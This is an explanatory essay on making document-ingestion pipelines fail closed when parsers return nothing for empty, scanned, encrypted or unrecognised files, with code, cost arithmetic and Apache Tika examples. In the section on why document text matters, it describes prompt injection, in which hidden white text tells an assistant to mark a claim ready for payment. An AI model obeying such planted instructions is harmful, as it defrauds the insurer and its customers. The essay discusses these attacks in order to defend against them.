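# Fail-Closed Quarantine at Data-Ingestion Boundaries: Empty, Encrypted and Unrecognised Files

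## Ingestion boundaries, parsers and the two ways a check can fail

Fail-closed quarantine is a rule for computer systems that take in documents from outside. If the system cannot inspect a file's contents, it holds the file in isolated storage, where no later program can reach it, until a person or a further check decides what to do with it. Insurers, courts and banks use these intake systems so that their staff don't have to open every file by hand. Many of these systems now pass the text to a language model, a program that answers questions and drafts documents from the text it receives.

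A system's ingestion boundary is the point where it first reads, checks and admits outside data. There, a program called a parser turns a file's bytes into structured content such as text, tables and metadata (facts about the file, like its author and date). Checks for harmful text then run on the parser's output. If the parser returns nothing, the checks have nothing to examine, and what happens next depends on a choice the system's designers made, perhaps without realising it.

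### One file, from mailbox to model

Suppose a policyholder with a burst pipe writes a two-page letter, saves it as a PDF and emails it to her insurer's claims address. The letter will usually pass through stages like the following, though some pipelines merge or reorder them.

The receipt stage takes an email message and decodes its attachment into a file, which is a string of bytes. It also outputs the file's name, the type the sender's mail program declared, the sender's address and the time of arrival. The sender controls the name and the declared type, so they are poor evidence of what the file contains.

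Type detection labels a file by comparing its opening bytes with a list of known signatures. A PDF, for example, normally begins with "%PDF-" and a version number. The label determines which parser gets the file. If no signature matches, the detector returns "unknown" or a catch-all label, and then either no parser runs or a general-purpose one tries to parse the file.

The parser takes the bytes and the label and returns a list of elements, which are units of content such as a title, a paragraph or a table. PDFs are hard to parse because they consist largely of instructions for placing characters and images at positions on a page, and need not record where a paragraph starts. The parser often has to infer that from spacing and font size. From the policyholder's letter, it might return eight elements, each with its page number: a title, six paragraphs and a table of repair costs.

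Inspection is any check for harmful or forbidden content. An antivirus scanner usually works on the original bytes, while a check for text that tries to manipulate a language model works on the elements. The recorded outcome of inspection is a verdict of clean, harmful, or unresolved, where unresolved means that the content was not fully inspected, whatever the reason. A system that can record only "clean" and "harmful" has to record an uninspected file as one or the other.

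If the verdict on the letter is clean, the indexing program cuts or joins its elements into passages and stores them in a searchable retrieval index. The program commonly attaches to each passage a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search for "water leak" can find a paragraph about a burst pipe. The index now holds the letter's handful of passages among thousands of others, some from the insurer's own policy documents.

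The language model is the last stage. When a claims handler asks whether the policyholder reported the leak in time, the system searches the index and copies the best-matching passages into the model's context, along with the handler's question and the insurer's standing instructions. The context is all the text the model receives for one answer. The model returns an answer, and in some installations it can also change the status of a claim or request a payment. A wrong verdict on a file is easy to correct while the file is still held at the boundary, but much harder once a month of answers may have used its passages.

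### Failing open and failing closed

Checks sometimes crash, run out of time or cannot read a file. When a check cannot finish, the system fails open if it lets the file through and fails closed if it withholds the file.

Electric door locks can be designed to fail open or fail closed. One kind holds the door shut with an electromagnet, so a power cut releases it. Another kind has a spring that keeps the bolt in place and needs current to draw it back, so a power cut leaves the door locked.

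Firewalls, which filter network traffic, are a software example. Some firewalls fetch their rules from a central server. *SC-24*, a guidance page from the security vendor UpGuard, lists among the weaknesses that attackers exploit a firewall that switches to allowing all traffic when it loses contact with that server. A firewall that failed closed would block all traffic instead, and the failure would be obvious because the office behind it would have no connection until the server came back.

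The older term "fail-safe" is confusing because safety engineers and security engineers can use it for opposite behaviour. To a safety engineer, a device is fail-safe if its failure hurts nobody, so a door in a burning building should fail unlocked. The lock trade follows this usage, selling electromagnetic locks as "fail-safe" and spring-bolted locks as "fail-secure". In computer security, "fail-safe" usually means that a failure blocks access.

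The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two ideas in its catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). One control, SC-24, covers the state a system enters when it fails. An earlier wording, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, distinguished a "known secure state", which protects information, from a "known safe state", which prevents injury to people. The newer wording, in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, drops the phrase "known secure state" but keeps the distinction. It also lists availability, along with confidentiality and integrity, among the things a failure should not destroy, so withholding a file does some harm even if security is the only concern.

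Sometimes one mechanism can satisfy both professions. Smith (2012), a security writer, gives the example of a shop whose back door is locked against thieves but has a panic lock that opens from the inside in an emergency. This works because the thieves and the staff are on different sides of the door. In a document pipeline, harmful and legitimate files arrive by the same route. Holding a claims letter for an hour injures nobody, but if a hospital receives test results through the same kind of pipeline, the secure response and the safe one may conflict.

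### Permission rather than exclusion

The security sense goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for multi-user computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They observed that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, but that the principles could make the flaws fewer and less serious. One of these is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965. Under this principle, nobody has access by default and the rules specify when to grant it, whereas the opposite design grants access by default and specifies when to refuse it.

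Saltzer and Schroeder argue that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. An overlooked object stays inaccessible if access requires explicit permission, but is left open if access is allowed unless a rule excludes it. A mistake in a permission rule tends to deny legitimate access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in an exclusion rule tends to allow unauthorised access, which may go undetected in normal use because ordinary users do not test whether they can reach things that should be closed to them.

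The insurer could run its mailbox on either an exclusion rule or a permission rule. An exclusion rule indexes every file unless the inspection found something harmful, while a permission rule indexes a file only if the inspection read it and found it clean. Suppose the inspection service breaks one morning and reports no findings for any file. The exclusion rule would let the day's letters into the index unchecked, and the claims handlers would notice nothing unusual. With the permission rule, letters would stop reaching the index, and someone would call the IT desk within hours.

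That phone call depends on somebody noticing that the letter is missing. A claimant who has heard nothing will chase her insurer, but nobody will chase one page out of a million that a program has collected from the web. In a bulk feed like that, a permission rule could go on refusing good files for months unless the operator counts the refusals. The argument that people will notice wrongly refused files is therefore strongest where each file has an owner who is waiting for it.

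In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with which users and programs may reach stored information, whereas the concern at a mailbox is which files may enter. Smith gives some support for applying their principles more widely, since he reads their wording as covering safety and control systems as well as access control. Saltzer and Schroeder did not present the principles as absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find that any resulting trouble does not matter.

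Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. They are therefore suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Smith calls the principle sensible but obsolete, because the decision is now split among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to make it alone.

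### What the NIST controls require

NIST's controls contain blanks that each organisation fills in, so their requirements vary in practice. The closest to a fail-closed rule is SC-7(18), "fail secure". It requires that if a device guarding a network boundary, such as a router, firewall or application gateway, stops working, the failure must not let information in or out without authorisation. A related control, SC-7(5), applies the permission rule to network traffic, which is denied by default and allowed by exception. In its discussion of secure failure, which myctrl.tools reprints, NIST extends the principle to any component, which should deny access when it fails.

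SI-10 covers input validation. The organisation names the inputs that need checking, and the system checks that each has the right form and an acceptable value. In NIST's example, a field for numbers from 1 to 100 rejects "387" and "abc". Further provisions call for predictable, documented behaviour when an invalid input arrives, limits on the sources or formats that the system accepts, and a deadline for staff to resolve validation errors. Another provides a manual override, evidently because staff will occasionally need to accept an input that fails validation. Only authorised people may use the override, and it leaves an audit record.

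These controls do not clearly cover a PDF that yields no text. The boundary device is still running, so "fail secure" probably does not apply, and the file may be a valid PDF, so input validation would have no reason to reject it. The rules for encrypted files are clearer. AC-4(4) requires an organisation to stop encrypted information from bypassing its filters. The organisation can decrypt the information, block it, end the session or use a method of its own. NIST extends "encrypted" to include encoded data that the filters do not recognise. AC-4(5) deals with files inside other files, and NIST's discussion of it rules out nesting deeper than the inspection tools can follow.

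NIST, however, places those two AC-4 provisions in a group that mainly concerns equipment for moving data between networks with different security policies, and it adds that ordinary commercial products generally lack such capabilities. An insurer's mail system is probably one of these products. For the empty result, the insurer could write its own rule under SI-17, under which each organisation lists the failures it cares about and a procedure for each, such as alerting an operator. NIST's minor release of August 2025 changed none of these controls.

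### Why document text is a security matter

Prompt injection is text placed in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. NIST describes an older form of the problem under SI-10, in which a program builds a command from text an attacker supplied and the receiving program interprets part of that text as an instruction. Conventional software can prevent this with an interface that carries data and commands separately, so that the data can't change what the command means. A language model has no equally firm separation, because it receives the insurer's instructions, the handler's question and the passages from the policyholder's letter as one sequence of text. A dishonest claimant could add a line in tiny white type telling any automated assistant to describe the claim as fully documented and ready for payment. A human reader would see a blank margin, but the parser would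 probably return the line as ordinary text. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions inside documents, but this learned tendency can fail. The words in a file therefore need inspection, as executable code long has, and a check can inspect only the words that the parser has extracted.

Three kinds of input yield no content to check. The first produces an empty result, or zero-element result, in which the parser finishes without an error but returns no content. This can happen when a policyholder photographs a letter and saves the picture as a PDF. The second is an encrypted file, which needs a password or key that the pipeline does not have. The third is a file in an unknown format, such as a drawing from a builder's design software, for which the pipeline has no parser.

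## Why an empty result is not a clean result, and the case for letting files through

A scanner commonly reports its work as a list of findings, with one entry for each harmful thing it has found. The obvious way to act on that list takes five lines in the programming language Python:

```python
findings = scan(parse(file))
if len(findings) == 0:
    admit(file)
else:
    block(file)
```

This works for the policyholder's letter. The parser returns eight elements, the scanner reads all eight and finds nothing wrong, and the program admits the file because the list of findings is empty. If she had sent a photograph of the letter instead, the parser would have returned no elements, so the list of findings would also have been empty. The program would have admitted the photograph and logged it as clean, although the scanner had read none of its text.

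Logicians call this vacuous truth. "Every element in this file is harmless" is true of a file with no elements, just as "all her sons are doctors" is true of a woman with no sons. Python's test for whether every member of a list meets a condition also returns true for an empty list. A programmer can therefore write each line of the check correctly and still admit files that nobody inspected.

A crash can also produce an empty result. Programmers often wrap a scanner in code that catches any error and returns an empty list, so that one damaged file doesn't stop the overnight run. A scanner that ran out of memory on page one then returns the same result as one that read the whole file and found nothing. *Data Quality at Ingestion* (2026), a guide from Unstructured, which sells document-parsing software, describes a similar problem in bulk loads. A job can succeed well enough to look healthy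 while dropping whole segments of the data, and unless someone compares what arrived with what should have arrived, "missing data can look like legitimate silence".

### Three verdicts

The repair is to let the program return "unresolved" as well, and to make "clean" the hardest verdict to get:

```python
def verdict(file):
    parsed = parse(file)
    report = scan(parsed.elements)
    if report.findings:
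        return "harmful"
    if (parsed.reached_end
            and len(parsed.elements) > 0
            and report.elements_read == len(parsed.elements)):
        return "clean"
    return "unresolved"
```

An empty list of findings is no longer enough for the function to return "clean". The parser must also have reached the end of the file and returned at least one element, and the scanner must have read as many elements as the parser returned. Without the requirement of at least one element, the photographed letter would pass, because zero elements read equals zero elements returned. Every other case falls through to "unresolved". The program that calls this function should also write "unresolved" in the file's record before inspection starts, so that the verdict is still correct if inspection crashes halfway.

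The test for findings comes first because a planted instruction on page one is enough to quarantine the file, whether or not the scanner reads page two.

This scheme leaves a blank sheet of paper unresolved, even though it is harmless. It can also give a clean verdict to a file with an unread page, because matching counts prove only that the scanner processed everything the parser gave it. If the parser skips a page and still reports that it reached the end, the counts agree.

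*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the long-running research on programs that may decline to answer, and distinguishes two reasons for declining. The program may be unable to tell which of two labels fits ("ambiguity rejection"), or the case may be too unlike anything in its training data ("novelty rejection"). An unreadable file is closer to the second, though more extreme, because the program has no content to compare. One design in the survey puts a separate filter in front of the classifier, and the filter alone decides which cases go through. Such a filter works with any classifier, and anyone can see why it rejected a case. The test for zero elements is a filter of this sort, so the insurer can change scanners without rewriting the test.

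### What the third verdict is worth

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 files a day. Its parser cannot read 300 of them, and 10 of the 10,000 are harmful. The scanner catches 95% of the harmful files it can read. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose also that the people behind the harmful files know the parser has limits, and send 5 of the 10 in a form it can't read. If the system fails open, all 5 get in. The scanner misses 5% of the other 5, an average of 0.25 a day, so the system admits 5.25 harmful files a day. If it fails closed, it admits 0.25 plus whatever the reviewers of the held files miss.

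Of the 300 unreadable files, 5 (1.67%) are harmful. If the scanner raises no false alarms, it passes about 9,695 of the 9,700 files it reads, and on average 0.25 of those (about 0.0026%) are harmful. An unreadable file is therefore about 650 times as likely to be harmful as one the scanner has passed, yet the five-line program labels both clean.

A better scanner would hardly help. One that caught 99% would lower the fail-open total from 5.25 to 5.05, and a perfect one would still leave 5.

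The result depends on senders being able to choose the form of the file. If harmful files were no more common among unreadable files than among the rest, only 3% of them, or 0.3 a day, would be unreadable. Failing open would then admit those 0.3 plus the 5% of the other 9.7 that the scanner misses, about 0.79 a day, while failing closed would admit about 0.49 plus the reviewers' misses. Holding 300 files a day would stop at most two harmful files a week. An unreadable file would still be about 20 times as likely to be harmful as a passed one (0.1% against 0.005%), but only because the scanner has removed most of the harmful files from those it can read.

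If the reviewers miss one harmful file in ten, the daily averages are as follows.

| Harmful files in unreadable form, out of 10 | Admitted when failing open | Admitted when failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (even spread) | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Persistent senders would push a fail-open system towards the bottom row, because an unreadable file always gets in and a readable one gets in once in twenty tries. Failing closed cuts the unreadable file's chance to one in ten. That is still twice the readable file's chance, so senders have some reason to prefer the unreadable form until the reviewers are as good as the scanner.

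A sender can do harm only with a file that defeats the insurer's check and that some later reader can still open. Without any skill, a sender could make a photograph of a page, which would work if the language model can read images, or a locked PDF with its password in the covering email.

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, analyse this kind of contest as a game. A decision-maker first announces which cases it will accept, refuse or decline to decide. Each applicant, who can change how a case looks but not what it is, then works out whether a disguise is worthwhile. The decision-maker loses 1 for a wrong decision and c, which is at most 1, for declining. Alkarmi et al. prove that the option to decline, used optimally, never leaves the decision-maker worse off, since it could always choose never to decline. They also prove that, if the classifier ranks cases sensibly,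 expecting disguises is no reason to decline less often.

In their worked example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Those above zero deserve acceptance, and nobody is willing to shift a score by more than K, which is less than 2 here. Without the option to decline, every applicant between −K and 0 moves up to 0 and is wrongly accepted, for an average loss of K/4. If c is below one half, the best policy declines every score between −K and K, because only deserving applicants can then raise their scores enough to be accepted. The remaining loss comes from declining the applicants just below zero and averages cK/4. If declining an applicant loses a tenth as much as an error, the average loss falls to a tenth of what it was.

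This model assumes failing closed, because an applicant gains nothing when the decision-maker declines to decide. In a fail-open system, an undecided file is treated like an accepted one, so declining to decide rewards the disguise. The insurer should also be careful with the finding that declining can deter manipulation, because it requires disguise to be fairly difficult, and locking a PDF takes a few seconds. If holding locked files discourages senders, it does so by lowering their chance of success, since the attempt takes almost no effort.

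### When holding a file pays

Whether to hold an uninspected file depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the file is harmful, L the loss if a harmful file gets in, r the share of harmful files that review catches, and c the cost of reviewing and delaying one file. Releasing the file costs p × L on average. Holding it costs c, plus p × (1 − r) × L for the harmful files that reviewers release by mistake. Holding is therefore cheaper when

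p × r × L > c

With p at 1.67%, r at 0.9 and c at $15, the left-hand side is 1.5% of L, so holding files saves money once L exceeds $1,000. Reviewing 300 files a day costs $4,500 and stops 4.5 harmful ones, which is $1,000 for each harmful file stopped. A single fraudulent payment for a burst pipe could easily exceed that. If harmful files are spread evenly, p is 0.1% and the threshold rises to about $16,700. An insurer that expected to lose a few thousand dollars per harmful file would then do better to release the files.

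This is closely related to Chow's rule, which determines when a recognition system should reject an input instead of labelling it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best such rule and relates the system's error rate to its rejection rate. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule for two labels. The system rejects an input if the probability of the more likely label is below t, a threshold between one half and one that depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the rule in terms of cost, so that the system rejects an input when the expected loss from the best available label exceeds the cost of rejection.

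The best guess for an unread file is usually "clean", because treating all 300 as harmful would turn away 295 good ones. That guess is wrong with probability p. If review were perfect, Chow's rule would be to hold the file whenever p exceeded c/L. Imperfect review raises this threshold to c/(r × L), which is the insurer's rule rearranged. For a loss of $10,000, the threshold is about 0.17%.

Nearly all unreadable files are fine, as an objector might say, but under the rule that fact settles little. It would be decisive, at 295 good files in 300, if a needless hold cost as much as a harmful admission. Hendrickx and colleagues note that when an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing, refusing should cost less than 0.5 to be worth considering, because random guessing between two labels costs 0.5 on average. The case for holding therefore depends on $15 being very small compared with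 L.

Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using it when a model has only estimated them from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, also shows that errors in the probabilities stop the rule from giving the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The insurer is in a worse position than either work considers, because it has to guess p for an unread file from the file's kind, its sender and the history of similar files, whereas a classifier that has seen an image can at least base its estimate on the image.

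The insurer can improve its guess only by having people open some of these files, which a fail-open system gives nobody a reason to do. Reviewing a random sample of 600 would cost $9,000 at $15 each. If p is 1.67%, the reviewers would find about nine harmful files, and if it is 0.1%, they would probably find one or none. This measurement is rough, but it is enough to distinguish the two cases above.

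A measurement of p taken while the quarantine is working will tend to be too low. The rule should use the p that the insurer would face if it let the files through. If holding works, senders give up on unreadable files and p falls. The rule then favours releasing the files, and once the insurer does so, the senders come back.

### The case for letting files through

Massacci (2019) argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that refusing access is not always safe. Saltzer and Schroeder could treat it as safe, he says, because they tacitly assumed that people use computer systems to obtain information. If the system refuses Alice a document, she can still use everything she could before, so she is no worse off. This reasoning fails when software controls heaters, cars and aircraft, because a refusal can leave someone unable to stop a machine that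 is doing the wrong thing.

Massacci cites an attack in Lappeenranta, Finland, where attackers flooded the internet connection of a building's heating system with traffic. The heaters kept rebooting to try to restore the connection, and the heating went off. A freezing week passed before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had also refused manual access. He reads the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 similarly. The pilots tried to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings, but the override failed and the software put the aircraft into a dive. He also complains that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but not how to choose.

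By Massacci's own reasoning, refusal is mostly safe at an insurer's mailbox, because the claims handler wants information and keeps whatever she already had. But a missing document can mislead her. If the letter reporting the leak is in quarantine when she asks the model whether the policyholder reported it in time, the model may find no report, and she may refuse a valid claim. The insurer can prevent this by showing her that a file is waiting, when it arrived and, if known, the claim number. It should leave out the file's name, because the sender chose it.

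Massacci's objection applies fully where a document starts or stops a physical process. Suppose a model schedules repairs from incoming engineers' notices. If the system withholds a notice that a boiler is unsafe, the boiler keeps running, and the people near it are worse off than if the notice had gone through.

Urgent documents raise the same difficulty even when no machinery is involved. A laboratory might send a hospital a blood result as a locked PDF at two in the morning. If delay creates a 1-in-500 chance of an injury the hospital values at $1 million, c rises from $15 to about $2,000. With the other numbers unchanged, holding the file is worthwhile only if L exceeds about $133,000. A lawyer who misses a deadline because a filing is in quarantine may also lose far more than a reviewer's time costs.

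In most such cases, a person urgently needs to know about the document, and the hospital can tell them without passing the file to a language model. It can keep the file out of the index and immediately alert the ward that the laboratory has sent something no program could open, so that a nurse can phone for the result. A court can record the time of receipt before it inspects a filing, so that nobody misses a deadline because of the hold. Both arrangements need someone on duty. If nobody is, and the file comes through a channel the hospital has good reason to trust, releasing it may be the better choice. The hospital should still record it as unresolved to show later users and programs that nobody checked it.

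Large internet companies have recently moved towards failing open, after outages in which their own control systems stopped legitimate traffic. On 12 June 2025, a policy change with unintended blank fields reached Service Control, the Google system that checks requests to its cloud services. The blank fields made Service Control crash repeatedly around the world, according to the Google report quoted by Willison (2025). According to a copy of the report on Ventrata's status page, Google will rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open" and lets a request through even if the corresponding check fails.

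Cloudflare (2025), which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had two outages within three weeks. On 18 November its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then said it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical traffic-handling systems. If a configuration file is corrupt, these systems are supposed to log the error and then either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Both companies evidently decided that stopping everything was worse than letting some requests through unchecked.

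If Cloudflare drops a web request, the visitor gets an error page and may leave. But a letter can stay in quarantine until the scanner is working again, so a short outage causes the insurer little more than a delay.

The companies have a stronger case during a long outage. While the scanner is down it can't read any file, whatever form the sender chose, so p is the rate among all files, 10 in 10,000 or 0.1%. The reviewers also couldn't open 10,000 files a day by hand. If the outage lasts for days, admitting files from known senders as unresolved may well do less damage than closing the mailbox. This reasoning fails if an attacker can crash the scanner with a specially made file, because the attacker can then choose when the insurer is unprotected.

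Attackers can also use the quarantine to deny service. If someone sent the insurer 3,000 unreadable junk files in a day, reviewing them would cost $45,000, and legitimate letters would wait behind them. The flood would also distort the hold-or-release rule. With 5 harmful files among 3,300, p falls to about 0.15%, and holding pays only if L exceeds $11,000. An insurer that applied the rule to the average unreadable file might start releasing files in the middle of an attack. It should estimate p separately for different senders and kinds of file, and cap the number of files that one sender can place in the queue. Neither measure does much against an attacker with thousands of email addresses, so the objection still partly holds.

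The remaining argument for release is that later defences may stop the harm. The model's training may lead it to ignore a planted instruction, or a person may have to approve every payment. If such defences prevent a share d of the loss, L in the rule becomes (1 − d) × L. Defences that prevent 80% of the loss would raise the threshold from $1,000 to $5,000, and if d is high enough, the insurer should release the file.

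The argument holds when the later defence doesn't depend on the failed inspection. A manager who compares each payment with the builder's invoice provides an independent check, but a content filter that uses the same parser will get the same empty result. People who approve payments may also look less carefully at a file that the log wrongly lists as clean, and so miss a problem they would otherwise have caught.

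A file with no extracted text adds no passages to the index, so it can do no harm there if no person or program ever opens the original. But letting it through does not help an honest sender either. The photographed letter enters the system as a clean file with no content, the claims handler's searches never find it, and the insurer loses the policyholder's report without knowing it.

### Closing on structure, leniency on meaning

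As a middle course, Unstructured recommends that pipelines fail closed when the structure of the data is wrong and "fail open with quarantine" when its meaning is uncertain. A structural fault prevents the system from parsing, storing or routing the data. A semantic fault leaves the data readable but doubtful, like a repair bill with next year's date. Under the definitions used here, failing open and quarantining are opposites, so Unstructured probably means that the pipeline should keep processing good records and hold doubtful ones separately.

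Its advice on individual records is clearer. A pipeline should reject a record that it cannot safely parse or route, quarantine one that might be useful after review, and convert a badly formed one only if the conversion provably loses nothing. It should also reject or quarantine a record that lacks a critical identifier, because without the identifier the system can't match the record to others or control who sees it. If a minor field is blank, the pipeline should accept the record and alert staff when the number of blanks suddenly rises.

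An encrypted file or one in an unknown format is a structural failure under this scheme. An empty result is harder to classify because the parser finished without an error and an empty list is valid output, so a check of structure alone could pass it. It should still count as a structural failure, because checks of meaning need text, and the body of a letter is as critical to a claim as the claim number. Leniency makes more sense for a file that the scanner has read in full and flagged as slightly odd. The insurer can then base p on evidence from the file itself, and can admit the bill with next year's date while someone asks the builder about it.

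By the end of its repair programme, Cloudflare had also settled on a mixture. Its systems now use the last configuration known to work where they can, which the company calls "fail stale". Where they can't, its engineers have chosen case by case between failing open and failing closed, according to whether reduced service is better than none. If a new version of an insurer's parser starts returning nothing for files that the old version could read, the insurer could similarly go back to the old version and run those files again. That would not help with a locked PDF, which no version of the parser can open without the password.

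## Parsers that return no content

A parser can finish without an error and return nothing for reasons other than a new software release. The file may be empty, it may contain images of text rather than text, or the program that should have read it may never have run. The result looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. An insurer should ask for another copy of an empty file, run text recognition on a scan, and repair its own server if a parser is missing.

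Most of the examples here come from Apache Tika and Unstructured's library. Tika is free software that identifies a file's type and passes the file to one of many parsers. Search systems often use it to extract text. Unstructured's library does a similar job and returns a list of elements.

### Files with nothing in them

A zero-byte file has a name but no contents, often because an upload was interrupted. Apache Tika's automatic parser raises a dedicated error for such files, documented in *Class ZeroByteFileException*. In *Allow users to configure behavior for zero-byte files*, Allison thinks Tika's developers chose this because an empty file would be unusual in a search system. He adds that zero-byte files are fairly normal inside other files, such as web archives, where their metadata may still matter. Users have been able to turn the error off since version 2.8.0.

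Older versions of Tika handled these files less cleanly. Caruana Galizia reported in *OfficeParser.parse called for zero-byte file with .doc extension* that Tika 1.16 treated an empty file as a Word document if its name ended in ".doc", and sent it to the Office parser, which failed. The insurer can avoid this by checking the file's size before any parser runs. An empty file can't carry a hidden instruction, so the only danger is a lost letter, and the insurer can ask for another copy without paying a reviewer $15.

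A blank document still has bytes, since even an empty spreadsheet contains a description of its sheets. Unstructured skips any sheet that contains no data, so a workbook of empty sheets produces no output, and the job doesn't list it as a failed file. If the insurer puts 500 files through one job and gets 488 outputs and 11 failures, it can find the missing file only by comparing both lists with its own record of what arrived. That file may not be blank to a human reader, because a sheet can hold a pasted photograph of an invoice and no filled cells. An operator should test whether the software counts such a sheet as empty.

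Text files containing only spaces caused a different problem, which Unstructured's *Fix*, a note on a code change, describes. The library's general-purpose function failed on these files because it could not work out their type. The note doesn't give the function's new return value, but it is probably an empty list. The insurer can check by running the note's short example, which parses a file containing one space and a line break, on its installed version of the library. If the function returns an empty list, the fix has replaced a visible failure with a silent one that only the pipeline's test for zero elements would catch.

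### Scans without a text layer

When a phone saves a photographed letter as a PDF, each page usually contains little more than a full-page image. Some scanning software adds a text layer, which is invisible text that people can search and copy. Without that layer, a parser that extracts only text returns none.

PyMuPDF, a common Python library for reading PDFs, returns an empty string for a scanned page with no text layer. It raises no error, because the page is valid. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes how the company turned web PDFs into training data for language models, reports that PyMuPDF and a similar library, pdfminer, fail on scans. pdfminer's text output normally ends every page with a form feed, an invisible page-break character. A 12-page scan can therefore come back as 12 characters, and a test for zero characters will miss it unless the program strips whitespace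 first.

Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts text from images. Since the first test release of version 2, Apache Tika has run OCR on PDFs automatically if it finds Tesseract, a free OCR program, on the computer (*Release 4.0.0*, 2026, which includes the notes for earlier versions). The same letter may therefore yield eight paragraphs on a developer's laptop that has Tesseract and nothing on the insurer's server if Tesseract is missing there.

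Unstructured's *Partitioning* describes a more helpful arrangement. The library's "hi_res" method, one of several for scans, uses a layout model to locate the blocks on a page, and the library runs Tesseract instead if that model isn't available. The guide also recommends switching to Tesseract manually if the layout model detects no text in an image, so an empty result from "hi_res" doesn't prove that the image has no words.

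### Parsers that never ran

The troubleshooting guide for Apache Tika warns that the software can be "silently forgiving of configuration mistakes". Each of its parsers depends on other libraries. If the library for Office files is missing, the Office parser doesn't load, and Tika logs this only if the operator started it with a particular option. A user of Apache ManifoldCF, which copies documents into search indexes, describes an early case in *the parsing in TikaExtractor always return empty result*. Tika returned no data until the user moved one of its program files to a different directory.

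Tika also has a parser, EmptyParser, that extracts nothing by design. According to Apache Tika's *Class EmptyParser*, it "always produces an empty XHTML document without even attempting to parse" the file. (XHTML is the markup in which Tika's parsers traditionally return text.) Apache Tika's *Class CompositeParser* describes how Tika looks for a parser that matches the file's type and uses a fallback if there is no better match. The 2.7.0 release notes refer to "the fallback/EmptyParser", as though the two were the same. EmptyParser is still part of version 4.0.0, released in August 2026.

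Tika's default fallback parser returns no content for a file it doesn't recognise. This is convenient for a search engine, which can still list the file by name, but dangerous for an inspection pipeline, because a file that Tika never opened produces the same output as a blank page. The version 3 documentation for CompositeParser includes a way to set a different fallback, and a pipeline that fails closed should install one that raises an error.

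The fallback can also return nothing for ordinary text. In October 2025, a user reported that Tika 3.0.0 returned an empty string for a plain text file in GB18030, a Chinese character encoding. Tika had given the file its catch-all label for unidentified bytes. Allison, in *The encoding format is ansi, GB18030 txt document, and the parsed content*, replied that text files are notoriously hard to detect and that Tika uses the file's name as a last hint. The user's program had passed only the bytes, and once it specified that the file was plain text, Tika extracted the content. A file's name can help choose a parser, even though the sender controls it, as long as the verdict still depends on what the parser read.

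Tika normally records which parsers handled each file, so the pipeline can mark a file as unresolved if the record lists only EmptyParser. In version 3, a property inside a document could overwrite this record. A sender couldn't use this to hide EmptyParser, which doesn't read a document's properties, but could disguise which of the real parsers had run. Apache Tika 4.0.0 fixed the problem.

### Errors and timeouts that look like blank pages

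Unlike in the previous examples, the parser sometimes does raise an error, but a later program discards it. A user of Apache ManifoldCF was getting Tika's zero-byte error and set the system to ignore Tika's exceptions. The documents then entered the search index without a content field. The project closed the report as "Not A Problem", presumably because the software had behaved as configured. Anyone searching that index would find documents that seem to have arrived normally but contain nothing.

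Errors can also get lost between a parser and the program that calls it. Many companies run Apache Tika as a server, which answers each request with an HTTP status code. In version 4.0.0, a request for a file's metadata returns 200, which normally means success, even if the parser hit an exception. The exception appears in a field of the reply. Version 3 returned 500, the usual code for a server error, when this happened. A program written for version 3 that checks only the code would treat the failed file as a success when used with version 4.0.0.

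In some failures, a request for the file's text returns code 422 along with whatever text the parser had already extracted. Version 4 no longer adds the error message to that text. If the calling program ignores the code, it will store the partial text as if it were complete.

When a file takes too long, the version 4 server returns code 503 and the word "TIMEOUT". Its default time limit for one task has risen from five minutes to an hour, and according to the release notes, no startup error will alert operators to the change. An insurer's mail program will probably stop waiting much sooner. It should then record the timeout, instead of returning an empty list, and try again when the server is less busy. Unstructured's email function also returns an empty list, plus a warning, for a PGP-encrypted message, so the program should add warnings to the file's record too.

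### How common textless PDFs are

To decide which PDFs needed OCR, Hugging Face labelled a sample by hand. Of 1,388 complete PDFs, 144 (about 10%) needed it, compared with 83 (about 36%) of 232 PDFs that the web crawler had cut short. The crawler cut files off at one megabyte for most of the period, and pictures take up more space than text, so the higher share of scans among the truncated files is unsurprising.

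In one crawl from 2023, 25.6% of the PDFs were incomplete. If the complete and incomplete PDFs in that crawl needed OCR at the same rates as the labelled ones, about 17% of all its PDFs would have needed it (0.744 × 10.4% + 0.256 × 35.8%). The 10.4% figure for complete files has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points if the labelled files were a random sample. It may also include scans with a badly garbled text layer, so it doesn't exactly measure how often a parser would return no text.

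Parse errors are harder to count. Hugging Face removed every PDF with a critical or moderate parsing error, but the published totals combine corrupted files with exact duplicates. Together, the two removals cut the collection from about 1.44 billion files to 1.29 billion, so corrupted files made up at most about a tenth of it, and perhaps much less.

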